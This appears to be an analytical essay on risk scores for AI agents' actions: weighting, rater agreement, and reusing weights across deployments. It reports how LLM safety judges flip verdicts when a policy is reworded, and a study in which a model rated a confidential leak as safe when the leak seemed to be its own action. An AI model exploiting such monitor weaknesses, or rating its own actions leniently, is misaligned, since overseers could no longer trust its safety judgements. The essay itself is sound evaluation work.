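A company that uses an agent may be better placed to choose weights than a framework's designers, because it knows how much harm its own mistakes do. But it might also choose weights to get the decisions it wants. For example, a manager annoyed by the automatic checks on emails could easily remove them by cutting the weight of reversibility. Fixing the weights before anyone sees the totals, and recording a reason for each, makes this harder.

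A language model can also influence the weights. In AURA, the model can propose new dimensions while the agent is running, and a reviewer's answers to the model's questions can change each dimension's weight. The score can then reflect unusual circumstances, but two identical actions can get different totals. Comparing the totals later requires a record of the weights used for each one.

A more objective method would be to collect past actions, record which ones caused harm and find the weights that best predict that harm. None of AURA, SkillVetBench and AIVSS uses weights fitted this way. One obstacle is the number of incidents required. A rough rule in medical statistics is to have at least ten bad outcomes for each weight, so a list of twelve dimensions would need about 120 incidents, and few companies have that many on record.

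Existing safeguards can also distort the fit. If a person stops every faulty migration at the shop, the records will show many migrations and no harm from them. A statistician might then conclude that a wide blast radius is safe and give it almost no weight. If the shop relied on that weight and stopped reviewing migrations, faulty ones would cause harm. The weights also depend on which outcome they are fitted to predict. Weights that predict the number of incidents may predict their cost poorly, because most incidents are small.

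### When the weights change a decision

Moving weight from one dimension to another changes the total by a simple amount:

change in total = weight moved × (score that gains weight − score that loses weight)

Weights therefore matter only when an action's scores differ. The shop's migration scores 8 for both reversibility and data sensitivity, so swapping their weights has no effect. Reading a customer record scores 0 for reversibility and 8 for data sensitivity, so the same swap adds 2.4 points, which is the 0.3 difference between the weights times 8.

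The table shows what happens if the shop doubles or halves any one weight and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

| Action | Scores | Shop's weights | Range after doubling or halving one weight | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer record | 0, 1, 8 | 1.9 | 1.2 to 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Edit a version-controlled file | 1, 3, 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Email a customer | 9, 1, 5 | 5.8 | 4.7 to 6.9 | 5.0 |
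| Run a migration on a production database | 8, 9, 8 | 8.3 | 8.2 to 8.5 | 8.3 |

None of these single changes would alter a decision, so the shop doesn't need to argue about whether reversibility's weight should be 0.5 or 0.45. But two totals are close to a threshold, and equal weights would raise the total for reading a record to 3.0, where it needs an automatic check. The shop should decide directly whether such reads need a check.

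AURA's sign-up form is also close to a threshold. Its total is 0.58, and AURA's sample threshold for human review is 0.60. Satta Chiris and Mishra don't give the weights, but suppose the five dimensions in the example count equally. Their scores must then add up to 5 × 0.58, or 2.9. Doubling the weight of consent, which scores 0.80, gives:

(2.9 + 0.80) ÷ 6 = 0.617

The form now goes to a person instead of getting an automatic safeguard. Raising the weight of consent by half would be just enough to bring the total to 0.60. Doubling the weight of reversibility, which scores 0.55, would lower the total to 0.575. A company that cared about consent could easily justify either weight, so the decision about this form depends heavily on a choice the example leaves open.

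Hossain and colleagues tested how much the weights affect scores on SkillVetBench and found almost no effect. Skills that poison an agent's memory average 2.11 on each of three dimensions, 2.00 on blast radius and 1.56 on data sensitivity. Their overall score is 6.65 with the published weights and 6.59 with equal weights. A skill for controlling Windows computers scores 8.0 with either set. They conclude that moderate changes in the weights wouldn't change the ranking, because the five dimension scores tend to rise together in malicious skills.

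That conclusion is plausible for typical malicious skills, but two similar examples are a weak test of a whole ranking. For example, a skill might permanently erase a user's own private keys, take no free text and be no more dangerous in combination with other skills. It would score 3 for data sensitivity, 3 for irreversibility and 0 for everything else. Its total would be 3.3 with the published weights, which is "benign" under the companion paper's cut-offs, and 4.0 with equal weights, which is "suspicious".

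### Dawes's defence of equal weights

The best-known defence of equal weights is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. It compares two kinds of weighted sum. "Proper" models use the weights that best predict a known outcome, such as students' later grades. "Improper" models get their weights another way, such as from intuition or by making them all equal. Dawes presented evidence that even improper models predict such outcomes better than experts' intuition, and that equal weights are quite robust.

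Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells one of Dawes's examples, a model that predicts a couple is happy if they have sex more often than they argue. In a colleague's data, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, while 28 of 30 happy couples did the reverse. The rule was right about 40 of the 42 couples.

Equal weights can predict about as well as fitted ones because a fitted model also fits chance patterns in its sample. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's summary of this argument, which includes the conditions that each predictor has some validity and that the scores are comparable, for example because they have been converted to ranks or standard scores. A standard score measures how far a value is from the average, relative to the usual spread.

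Risk scores for agents often fail to meet these conditions. Checking whether a dimension is valid requires comparing it with an outcome, and most of these frameworks have no record of harm to compare it with. Scoring every dimension from 0 to 10 doesn't make the scores comparable in Dawes's sense either. Suppose the shop's actions typically vary by 3 points on reversibility but by only half a point on data sensitivity. After conversion to standard scores, one point of data sensitivity would count six times as much as one point of reversibility. The conversion would also make each score depend on the agent's usual work, so giving the agent new tasks could change the score of an old one.

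Dawes also applied equal weights to the choice of a bullet for Denver's police. This choice resembles scoring an agent's actions more closely than predicting grades does, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about how to trade one kind of harm against another. Choosing equal weights is then a value judgement, and their success at predicting grades is not evidence that the judgement is right.

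A model that is right about most cases can miss the few that matter most. Two errors in 42 is a good result for predicting whether couples are happy, but it would be a terrible result if both errors led to deleted production databases. Equal weights are still a sensible starting point for a company that has no evidence about its trade-offs, if its dimensions don't overlap and a separate rule catches extreme scores.

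## Whether different raters give the same scores

Arguing about the weights makes little sense until raters agree on the scores, because a weight multiplies whatever score a rater gives, including a mistaken one. Suppose two employees of the online shop score the same email to a customer. One gives it 9 for reversibility because nobody can unsend it. The other gives it 3 because a correction would repair most of the harm. If they agree on everything else, their totals are 5.8 and 2.8, so the email gets an automatic check with the first rater's scores and goes ahead unchecked with the second's. Their disagreement changes the email's total by 3 points, while doubling or halving any one of the shop's weights changes it by at most 1.1.

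Agreement means that different raters, or the same rater on different days, give the same action the same score. A simple percentage can be misleading when most actions look alike. If two raters each flag 1% of actions at random, they agree on 98% of them. Researchers therefore often use a coefficient such as kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

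Perfect agreement gives 1, and the two random raters get 0.

Raters can agree on scores that aren't valid, meaning scores that don't track real harm. For example, if everyone at the shop wrongly believes that the backups work, they will all give deletions the same low score. Agreement is easier to test because it requires only a second rater, while testing validity requires a record of what went wrong. But poor agreement limits validity, since two conflicting scores for the same action can't both be correct.

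### Human raters

CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, has detailed definitions and many professional users, so it is a good test of how far a written rubric can produce agreement. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 of these users to score four written cases each, using version 3.1. The study focused on three properties that experts had described as troublesome. One, Scope, records whether a flaw affects anything beyond the component that contains it. For each of five flaws, about 60% of participants said no and 40% said yes, and the agreement coefficient, which resembles kappa, was below 0.1.

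Another property is whether an attack requires a user to do something. For a flaw that leaves malicious code on a web page, 58% said it does. The rest disagreed, mostly because they didn't count visiting the page as doing something. The official examples do count a visit, but 30% of participants had never read the official documents.

Nine months later, 59 participants scored two of their earlier cases again. 68% of them changed the severity band of at least one case, and 51 of the 118 ratings changed. Years of experience with CVSS made no detectable difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the documents while scoring were more accurate. One participant admitted to choosing an arbitrary answer to bring the total down to "low", and when a rater chooses the total first like this, the weights don't affect it.

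Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose difficult properties, so raters may agree more on the rest of CVSS. The current version has also replaced Scope with separate questions about damage to the flawed system and to other systems. Disagreement still matters for agents, because AIVSS starts from a CVSS score and any disagreement about that score carries over. Blast radius is also hard to rate for much the same reason as Scope, since raters have to decide where one system ends and another begins.

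The study also cites a 2018 critique by Spring and colleagues, who objected that the CVSS formula has no empirical or theoretical justification. This problem is separate from inconsistent ratings, because even with a fully justified formula, raters who disagreed about Scope would produce different scores.

Four studies from 2026 had people rate agents or their skills. *SkillSelect-Serve* describes a system that recommends skills to agents. *CI-Work* tests whether office agents keep sensitive information private. *AgentBoundary*, by Yang, Mi and colleagues, tests whether agents can tell permitted actions from forbidden ones that look similar. The fourth study is *AURA-Eval*.

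| Study | What people rated | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| *SkillSelect-Serve* | Risk of 120 skills, on four levels | Kappa 0.93 |
| *AURA-Eval* | Agents' awareness of risk, type of action and safety, in 243 samples | Alpha 0.74 (similar to kappa) |
| *CI-Work* | Whether an agent's final action used sensitive information | Kappa 0.66 |
| Yang and colleagues | Risk of the tool calls in a task, on four levels | 91.5% identical |

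These figures are much better than those for Scope, but some of them overstate how well raters agree. The highest kappa comes from only two people. *AURA-Eval* dropped eight samples because the scenario was ambiguous or several labels were defensible, but a company can't drop its ambiguous actions. The 91.5% isn't corrected for chance agreement, which may account for much of it, since 14 of the 17 systems in that study acted safely in more than 90% of tasks.

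The disagreements in Yang and colleagues were also large. Counting ratings one level apart as agreement raised the agreement rate only from 91.5% to 91.7%. So when two people disagreed about the risk of a tool call, they were almost always at least two levels apart on the four-level scale, with one seeing little or no risk and the other a serious one.

### Language models compared with people

People can't score every tool call, so most automatic systems rely on a language model. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, collected 2,293 records of agents' behaviour, which experts labelled safe or unsafe. On the records about accidental harm, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 82% of the labels and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking matched 68%. Newer models have replaced both, but one finding doesn't depend on their age. The experts labelled ambiguous records twice, once by a strict standard and once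 by a lenient one:

| Model | Matches strict labels | Matches lenient labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68% | 83% |

Which model is more accurate depends on how cautious the labelers were. Matching human labels therefore shows that a model agrees with the labelers, and it is evidence of validity only if the labels correspond to harm.

A study's definition of agreement can also hide important errors. Yang and colleagues report that their model's risk scores agreed with people's in 96.7% of comparisons, but this figure counts scores one level apart as agreeing. On their scale of 0 to 3, a tool call passes if it scores 2 or 3. If a person scores a tool call 1 and the model scores it 2, the two count as agreeing even though only the model would pass it. A model that gave every call a 2 would count as agreeing with every human score except 0.

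In *SkillSelect-Serve*, too, the model's risk ratings were never more than one level away from the human ratings. But people rated six of the 120 skills high-risk, and the model rated all six medium. A rule that blocked only the skills the model rated high-risk would have let all six through.

Errors in one direction are worse than scattered ones, because averaging can't remove them. In *CI-Work*, the model matched the human consensus 88% of the time. In 38 of the 43 mismatches, people marked the agent as using sensitive information and the model did not. A shop that relied on such a model to rate data sensitivity would get scores that were too low, and averaging several runs probably wouldn't correct them.

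### Disagreement between models and sensitivity to wording

Hossain and colleagues had four language models score the same labelled set of skills with the same formula. Their results varied widely:

| Model | Average score out of 10 | Skills it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.06 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-7B | 4.99 | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.57 | 43% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.74 | 35% |

Replacing the model can change the average score by 3.83 points, whereas using equal weights changed the score in the memory-poisoning example by only 0.06. The model with the highest average score also flagged fewer than half of the skills, so a model's scores may not match its own verdicts. All four models are old and fairly small, and stronger ones may differ less. Still, ratings from a single model, such as Anthropic's ratings of tool calls, can't show how another model would have scored the same actions.

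Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested newer models. Each model read a record of an agent's behaviour and a written safety policy, then decided whether the behaviour was safe. The researchers asked the same question three times, then reworded the policy. Three people had to confirm that the rewording didn't change the policy's meaning. The researchers also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

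| Model | Verdicts that differ when the question is repeated | Extra changes after rewording | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | None | 59.0% |

Repeating a question is a poor test of a model's reliability by itself. Gemini 3 Flash nearly always gave the same verdict when a question was repeated, yet it was the most sensitive to rewording. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, changed its verdict no more often when a question was reworded than when it was repeated, but it still did so on 6.3% of repeats.

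For three of the models, moving a policy's exceptions to the front changed more verdicts than any other rewording, up to 9.1% beyond the usual variation. Adding irrelevant details, such as a version number, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts. Pairs of the smaller models agreed on 63% to 88% of records.

Nearly all the changes in the last column are from unsafe to safe, as they should be with a good rater. They are large partly because Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous records. But they mean that a company's written policy acts as a hidden threshold. Rewriting "any violation" as "clear and significant violations" could change more decisions than adjusting the weights.

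Research on judging text suggests that numerical risk scores may be less stable than these yes-or-no verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 models pairs of instructions that differed only in wording, and of its four tasks, the one with an ordered rating scale had the least stable results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) changed the instructions while keeping the same model, and this moved the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points. Within individual categories, the effect was 39.6 points for copyright and zero for harassment. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were better at spotting violence than unsafe financial advice. If the same holds for agents' actions, some dimensions will have much noisier scores than others, and a company should check each one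 separately.

### An agent that rates its own actions

An agent that scores its own actions as it works may rate them as safer than it would in a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions either in a new conversation or as a follow-up in a conversation where the model appeared to have taken the action itself. Models often rated the same action as safer in the follow-up. In one email test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared to be its own.

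Telling a model that it had written something made little difference. The bias came mainly from the action's position in the conversation and was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, so tests that use actions from elsewhere can easily miss it. In a coding test, a model separated correct from faulty code almost perfectly (0.99, where 0.5 is chance) when the code came from elsewhere, even if the conversation presented the code as the model's own. Its score dropped to between 0.89 and 0.92 for code it had actually written.

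AURA, Satta Chiris and Mishra's framework, includes a software package that lets agents assess their own actions while they run. A company using such a package should have each action scored in a new conversation. It should also test the scorer on actions from the agent the scorer will supervise, because a standard set of examples could make the scorer look more reliable than it is.

### ARC's transaction agent

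ARC shows that even a rubric's designers can depart from it. Its rubric for action authority gives 1 to agents that only read or advise, 2 to those that create or modify content, and 3 to those with "full transaction execution authority". Liu and colleagues give 1 to their illustrative transaction agent, even though they describe it as executing purchases and payments.

Correcting that one score to 3 raises the agent's total from 15 to 17 and its average from 1.25 to 1.42. That 3 alone moves the agent from medium to high risk, so it would need much heavier controls.

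The rubric doesn't define "full" authority, so two careful users could reasonably disagree about an agent with a spending cap. A user who takes "full" to mean unlimited would give the agent a 2, which would keep it in the middle tier. But an agent that makes payments can't be "read-only or advisory" on any reading.

Other scores for the same agent are doubtful too. It gets 2 for memory, meaning it remembers a single session, but Liu and colleagues say it can use account history "across sessions", which fits a 3. It gets 1 for reversibility, meaning fully reversible, but many payments are hard to recover. The profile is only an illustration, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently. Still, a user who copied its scores for a real payment agent would choose controls that are too light.

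Because ARC sets an agent's tier by its highest score, a single slip of this kind can change the tier. In an average of twelve dimensions, an error of one level would move the result by only 0.08. If raters wrongly gave a 3 in 2% of cases, independently on each dimension, about 22% of agents that belong in the middle tier would end up in the top one.

### Which frameworks have published tests

Xu and colleagues published an expert audit of their insurance method and a test of how well it predicts failure. Hossain and colleagues compared SkillVetBench's verdicts with known labels and report that it caught all 78 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 22 harmless ones, but they also give a precision of 0.96, which would imply about three. The comparison tested the language model's overall verdict, not the weighted score. They also compared language models with one another as raters,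 but not with people scoring the same five dimensions.

Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation of ARC but report no test of it. AURA, AIVSS, CBRA and Recursive Governance appear to have no published test of whether raters agree or whether scores predict outcomes. Singapore's guidance has no score to test. For most of these frameworks, nobody knows whether scores would vary more between two people using the same framework or between two frameworks used by the same person.

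### Ways to reduce disagreement

Scored examples help more when they resemble the case being scored. Luo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking three similar past cases with explained verdicts, and its accuracy on one test rose from 81% to 96%. Three randomly chosen cases raised it only to 83%. The shop could keep a short list of scored examples, such as an email with a wrong delivery date (3) and one that reveals another customer's address (10). The list should appear on the scoring form, because many CVSS users never open the manual.

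Fixed rules can replace judgement wherever software can look up the answer, such as how many recipients an email has or whether an address is outside the company. The SkillVetBench rubric partly does this by listing sent messages, deletions and financial transactions as irreversible. Rules make scores consistent but not necessarily valid. For example, this rubric gives a refundable payment the same top score as a leaked secret.

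Using several raters reduces errors that they don't share. Weng and colleagues found that rewording affected different records in different models. For any two models, both changed their verdicts on less than a fifth of the records where at least one did. A panel of different models could therefore outvote many of these errors. It would not correct errors that all its members share, so the company still needs people to check a sample of the results.

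Companies can also publish how unreliable a rater is. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that reports how a model responds when questions are repeated and when policies are reworded or made stricter or more lenient. The card includes a summary score, but its weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 are again the designers' judgement, so the card also shows the separate results.

For individual actions, the shop can report the range of its raters' totals instead of the average. The two employees' totals for the email, 2.8 and 5.8, are on opposite sides of the threshold at 3, which their average of 4.3 doesn't show. The range shows that the shop must decide how to score a message that a correction could repair. If the same employees gave the migration 7.6 and 8.3, a person would review it either way, so they wouldn't need to resolve the disagreement.

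## Whether weights carry over from one deployment to another

Suppose the online shop's raters agree on every score, and its managers can defend their weights of 0.5 for reversibility, 0.3 for blast radius and 0.2 for data sensitivity. A clinic that books appointments through a similar agent might copy these weights, along with the thresholds of 3 and 7, instead of setting its own. This transfer saves work, but the clinic's agent has different tools, permissions, data and oversight, so the copied numbers may not mean the same thing there.

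### The argument against transfer

The case against copying has five premises:

1. Scales cover different ranges in different deployments, and a weight depends on the range of its scale.
2. Agents make different mistakes in different deployments, and different safeguards catch them.
3. The agents can harm different people, who have different priorities.
4. How much one dimension matters depends on the levels of the others, which also differ.
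5. Thresholds depend on what a review costs locally and how well it works.

So a good reason for using certain weights and thresholds in one deployment is not automatically a reason for using them in another. Copied weights may still work well, and two branches of the same shop could probably share theirs. Each premise of this argument also faces a serious objection.

Companies can handle differing ranges by defining their scales in fixed units. If every deployment gives one point of blast radius per 100 people affected, a point means the same at the shop and the clinic. This works for anything people can count. Data sensitivity is harder to standardise, because the shop's worst data may be card numbers while the clinic's may be psychiatric notes. A common scale would have to extend to the worst data any organisation holds. Most of the shop's data would then fall within the bottom few points,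 where raters would struggle to tell one kind from another.

Error rates can differ between models even when the tools and rules are identical. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, had three language models propose commands to the same database. In one task, the agent had to retire a table that looked unused but still mattered. Under loose rules that allowed the deletion, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini deleted the table in all five runs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two.

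Error rates arguably belong in a separate estimate of likelihood, so they are no reason to change weights that compare one harm with another. That is right if a better model or safeguard reduces every risk in the same proportion, but most safeguards reduce some risks more than others. The clinic may hold outgoing emails for ten minutes but have no usable backups, which makes its emails less risky than the shop's and its deletions riskier. It should then change its scores for those actions, but it could still keep the shop's weights. Different safeguards are a stronger reason to change weights fitted to past incidents, because those weights also reflect the safeguards of the place where the incidents happened.

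Priorities differ too. The shop's customers may care most about losing an order, and the clinic's patients about confidentiality. If the clinic gave data sensitivity a weight of 0.6 and the other two dimensions 0.2 each, reading a record would score 5.0 instead of 1.9 and trigger an automatic check. There is a good argument for a common minimum, such as a rule that a person reviews every disclosure of health data, because a person's interest in privacy arguably doesn't shrink when a shop holds the data, and companies arguably shouldn't be free to discount harm to outsiders. Reasonable people can still disagree about how to trade an hour without bookings against one lost record.

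The fourth premise matters because a weighted sum can only approximate harms that interact. Suppose the real harm from an action is its permanence multiplied by its reach. One more point of permanence then adds 2 to the harm in a deployment where a typical action has a reach of 2, and 8 in one where the typical reach is 8. The best weight for permanence would therefore differ between the two deployments even if everyone agreed about what counts as harm. A company could build the interaction into the combination rule, for example with a gate, and transfer the rule, but that works only if the interaction is the same in both places. A reversibility gate that suits an insurer would wrongly give a risk score of zero to a clinic's agent that reads every patient's file.

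Review costs give the clearest reason to reset thresholds. A review is worth doing when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. The table applies this test to default figures from the insurance method of Xu and colleagues, assuming that a mistake would cost all of the customer's average assets and that a reviewer would always catch it.

| Type of customer | Cost of one review | Average assets | Chance of loss at which a review pays |
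|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only work | $20 | $2,000 | 1.0% |
| Customer support | $45 | $12,000 | 0.38% |
| Software company | $80 | $35,000 | 0.23% |
| Financial operations | $220 | $250,000 | 0.09% |

The financial firm should start reviewing at about one-eleventh of the risk that justifies reviewing read-only work. But it could do this by changing only the threshold, so this difference is not a reason against copying the weights.

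Thresholds also depend on how the local tools divide up the work. In an early version of Chen's rules, a single $500 refund was too large to go ahead, but ten $50 coupons could, because each was below the limit. A later version fixes this, but a company that copied a per-action threshold could bring the problem back if its own tools worked in smaller steps.

### AURA's claim of transferable thresholds

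Satta Chiris and Mishra say that normalising AURA's total to a 0–100 scale makes it comparable across tasks and systems, "enabling transferable thresholds". Dividing by the sum of the weights removes one arbitrary difference, since weights of 5, 3 and 2 give the same result as 50, 30 and 20.

However, scores on the same range can still represent different levels of risk. A score of 60 might correspond to an expected loss of $20 at the shop and $20,000 at a bank, and the division would not reveal the difference.

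Dividing by the sum of the weights can hide a difference in stakes between deployments. Suppose every kind of mistake does ten times as much harm at the bank. Multiplying all the bank's weights by ten wouldn't change its overall scores, because the sum of the weights would also grow tenfold. Only the ratios between weights affect the overall scores. The bank would have to reflect its higher stakes in its scores on each dimension or in its thresholds, and if it changes its thresholds, they haven't transferred.

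Adding dimensions can also lower an action's score without making the action any safer. The shop's migration scores 83 on AURA's scale, well above the sample threshold of 60 for human review. A delivery company might run the same migration with the same three scores and weights, but add two dimensions for physical safety, each with a weight of 0.2. If the migration scores 0 on both, its total falls to 83 ÷ 1.4, or about 59, and no person reviews it. AURA can avoid this by leaving out dimensions that don't apply to an action, but two deployments that make this choice differently still can't share a threshold.

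Satta Chiris and Mishra list preset weights for sectors such as healthcare and finance as future work. Sector weights could support a shared threshold if someone adjusted both the scores and the weights until 60 meant the same acceptable risk in every sector. That would require evidence about harm in each sector, which the division doesn't provide.

### Industry weights in the insurance method

Xu and colleagues take a more promising approach. They use the same five dimensions everywhere, vary the weights by industry and convert the result into money. The score for an action is:

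score = irreversibility × (w₁ × σ(blast radius) + w₂ × uncertainty + w₃ × timing + w₄ × attribution)

Irreversibility is the gating dimension. Uncertainty measures how unsure the agent seems about the action, and attribution measures how clearly the logs would tie a loss to the agent. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the blast radius score below 1.

The last column of the table shows the result of applying each industry's weights to the production migration. The paper gives only the coding result. The migration scores 0.90 for irreversibility, 0.85 for blast radius (0.70 after applying σ), 0.40 for uncertainty, 0.80 for timing and 0.90 for attribution.

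| Industry | Blast radius | Uncertainty | Timing | Attribution | Migration's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.621 |
| Document work | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.630 |
| Web and support | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.662 |
| Financial | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.675 |

With coding weights, the score is 0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.621. Switching to financial weights raises it by only 0.054. If the database could reliably roll the change back and irreversibility fell from 0.90 to 0.2, the score with coding weights would drop to 0.138. For this action, scoring irreversibility correctly matters far more than choosing the right industry's weights.

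Weights matter more when an action's other scores are far apart. For example, two invented payments both have an irreversibility of 0.90 and a timing value of 0.50. One is a single payment with a complete log (blast radius 0.50 after applying σ, uncertainty 0.20, attribution 0.95). The other is a batch that several agents prepared together (blast radius 0.70 after applying σ, uncertainty 0.80, attribution 0.30). The single payment scores 0.48 with coding weights and 0.60 with financial weights, while the batch scores 0.54 and 0.45. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore stop only the batch with coding weights and only the single payment with financial weights.

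Xu and colleagues chose the weights to reflect the economics of each industry, not to fit data. Attribution gets half the weight in finance because disputes over claims and regulatory responsibility dominate there. Blast radius gets the most weight in coding because one edit can spread through many systems, but it doesn't have the most influence. Blast radius can't be negative, so σ never falls below 0.5, and going from the narrowest to the widest possible reach adds less than 0.175 before the gate. Going across the full range of uncertainty or attribution adds 0.25.

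Even a company in the right industry should hesitate to copy these weights, because they serve an insurer's purpose. Clear logs raise the score because they make a loss easier to claim. But for a bank that runs its own agent, clear logs usually make a mistake easier to find and repair, and AIVSS likewise treats the lack of a clear record as the danger. A bank that copied the financial weights would give half the weight to a dimension that raises the score when it should lower it for the bank's purposes.

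### From a score to an expected loss

To price a whole run, Xu and colleagues add 60% of the average action score to 40% of a measure of the worst actions. They then turn this run score, R, into a probability:

chance of failure = σ(a × R + b)

The default values are a = 6 and b = −3. The expected loss is this chance multiplied by the amount at stake, which is $29,200 in the migration case. In the last two rows below, that case changes and the run's other actions stay the same.

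| Version of the migration | Action score | Run score | Chance of failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding weights, irreversibility 0.9 | 0.621 | 0.290 | 22.1% | $6,453 |
| Financial weights, irreversibility 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.315 | 24.8% | $7,250 |
| Coding weights, irreversibility 0.2 | 0.138 | 0.068 | 7.0% | $2,040 |

The amount at stake affects the expected loss more than the weights do. On average, the method's financial customers have about seven times the assets of its software companies, while changing the weights raises the expected loss by 12%.

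An insurer pays only part of a loss, so Xu and colleagues subtract a deductible, cap the payment, and reduce it if the customer keeps a share of the risk or if the logs don't clearly show that the agent was responsible. Attribution therefore affects both the action score and the payment. The premium, which also includes a charge for rare, severe losses, comes to $12,324 for the migration, nearly twice the expected loss.

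When moving to a new field, Xu and colleagues keep the definitions of the dimensions and refit only *a* and *b*, using a small set of runs with known outcomes. Even the sign of *a* can change. Coding agents tend to fail in runs with many risky actions, but a customer-service agent may fail because company policy stops it from acting at all, in which case a low score would predict failure. This is strong evidence against a universal link between score and failure, though part of the problem is the choice of outcome, since an agent that refuses to make a forbidden refund has failed at its task without harming anyone.

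Refitting a and b can't correct bad weights. If the weights rank two runs in the wrong order, the link either keeps that order or reverses the order of every pair. The method therefore recalibrates the overall level of risk, but the trade-offs between dimensions still depend on judgement.

### What the insurance study tested

The most direct test of transfer, by Xu and colleagues, used 1,000 real coding-agent runs, each assigned to one of four customer types. They calibrated prices on three types, tested them on the fourth, and compared the average error with that of a single flat price for the product.

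| Customer type left out | Runs | Error of flat price | Error of full method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 709 | $4,067 | $271 | 93.3% |
| Financial operations | 41 | $6,080 | $1,890 | 68.9% |
| Read-only work | 162 | $2,558 | $10 | 99.6% |
| Customer support | 88 | $2,322 | $154 | 93.4% |

These large reductions are weak evidence about whether the weights transfer. A flat price ignores everything about the customer, so almost any method that uses the customer's assets should do better. The study also used its own rules, not insurance claims, to set the "true" losses, so the test shows that the method can reproduce those rules for a new type of customer when given that customer's circumstances. The method did worst on financial customers, where the sample was smallest and the losses most extreme. Companies may most want insurance in high-stakes fields like finance.

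An expert audit gives some support to the rules. A second expert checked suggested labels for 300 runs and accepted 295 unchanged, though seeing a suggestion first probably makes agreement more likely. In the same audit, the reasoning behind the estimated loss was rated fully sound in only 53.7% of the runs and partly sound in the rest. Xu and colleagues say the audit supports the direction of the labels but not their size.

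The evidence from real failures is weaker than it first appears. The method's reported 0.637 for predicting failed coding runs is below the trained sequence model's 0.676, and the same paper lists the run score by itself at 0.548, close to chance. This metric depends only on how the runs are ranked, and a link with two adjustable numbers can't improve the ranking except by reversing it entirely, so something besides the run score and its link must have produced the 0.637. The score also lacked one of its five dimensions, because the records contained no measure of uncertainty.

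The study used synthetic runs to test the effect of removing each dimension in turn. Xu and colleagues generated most of the dimensions by adding noise to a hidden failure rate, then checked how well the score recovered that rate. Removing attribution slightly improved the ranking, from 0.948 to 0.955, although attribution has half the weight in finance. A score using only irreversibility and blast radius still reached 0.921. Real failures may depend on the dimensions differently.

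The paper is inconsistent about timing, so the migration's score in the worked example could be 0.635 or 0.527. That difference is twice the effect of switching from coding to financial weights. The paper also describes its measure of the worst actions as an average over the worst fifth, which would be two of the example's ten actions, but the example uses only the migration. Averaging the worst two would lower the chance of failure from 22% to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. The migration would then no longer trigger an alarm, because the example's alarm threshold is 15%.

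### Shared dimensions with local weights

A company can reuse a framework's definitions and scales without reusing its weights. *CASEL* (2026) describes a system that decides whether an agent should run a tool call, check it first or ask a person. The system keeps most of its design fixed and sets its main parameters from each deployment's own record of costs and harms. The paper also cites an earlier system, RAGScope, whose cut-off worked poorly on new data sources but recovered after 100 to 200 labelled local examples.

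A shop could realistically label that many examples, but a random sample would contain few dangerous actions. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, 200 random actions would include only one or two. The shop would need to pick out risky actions, and its labels would be judgements about what might go wrong rather than records of actual harm.

Tests on question-answering models show that transfer between similar tasks can fail by making a system too cautious. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) examines thresholds that decide when a model should answer and when it should abstain. On ARC, a multiple-choice test, the model answered 28.8% of the questions with a threshold set on another multiple-choice test, MMLU, compared with 69.5% with a threshold set on ARC itself. When a threshold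 was transferred between two collections of trivia questions, the model answered nothing. The paper attributes this to incompatible score distributions, but the model also answered nothing when the threshold was set using only examples from the collection being tested, so the failure can't be due to transfer alone.

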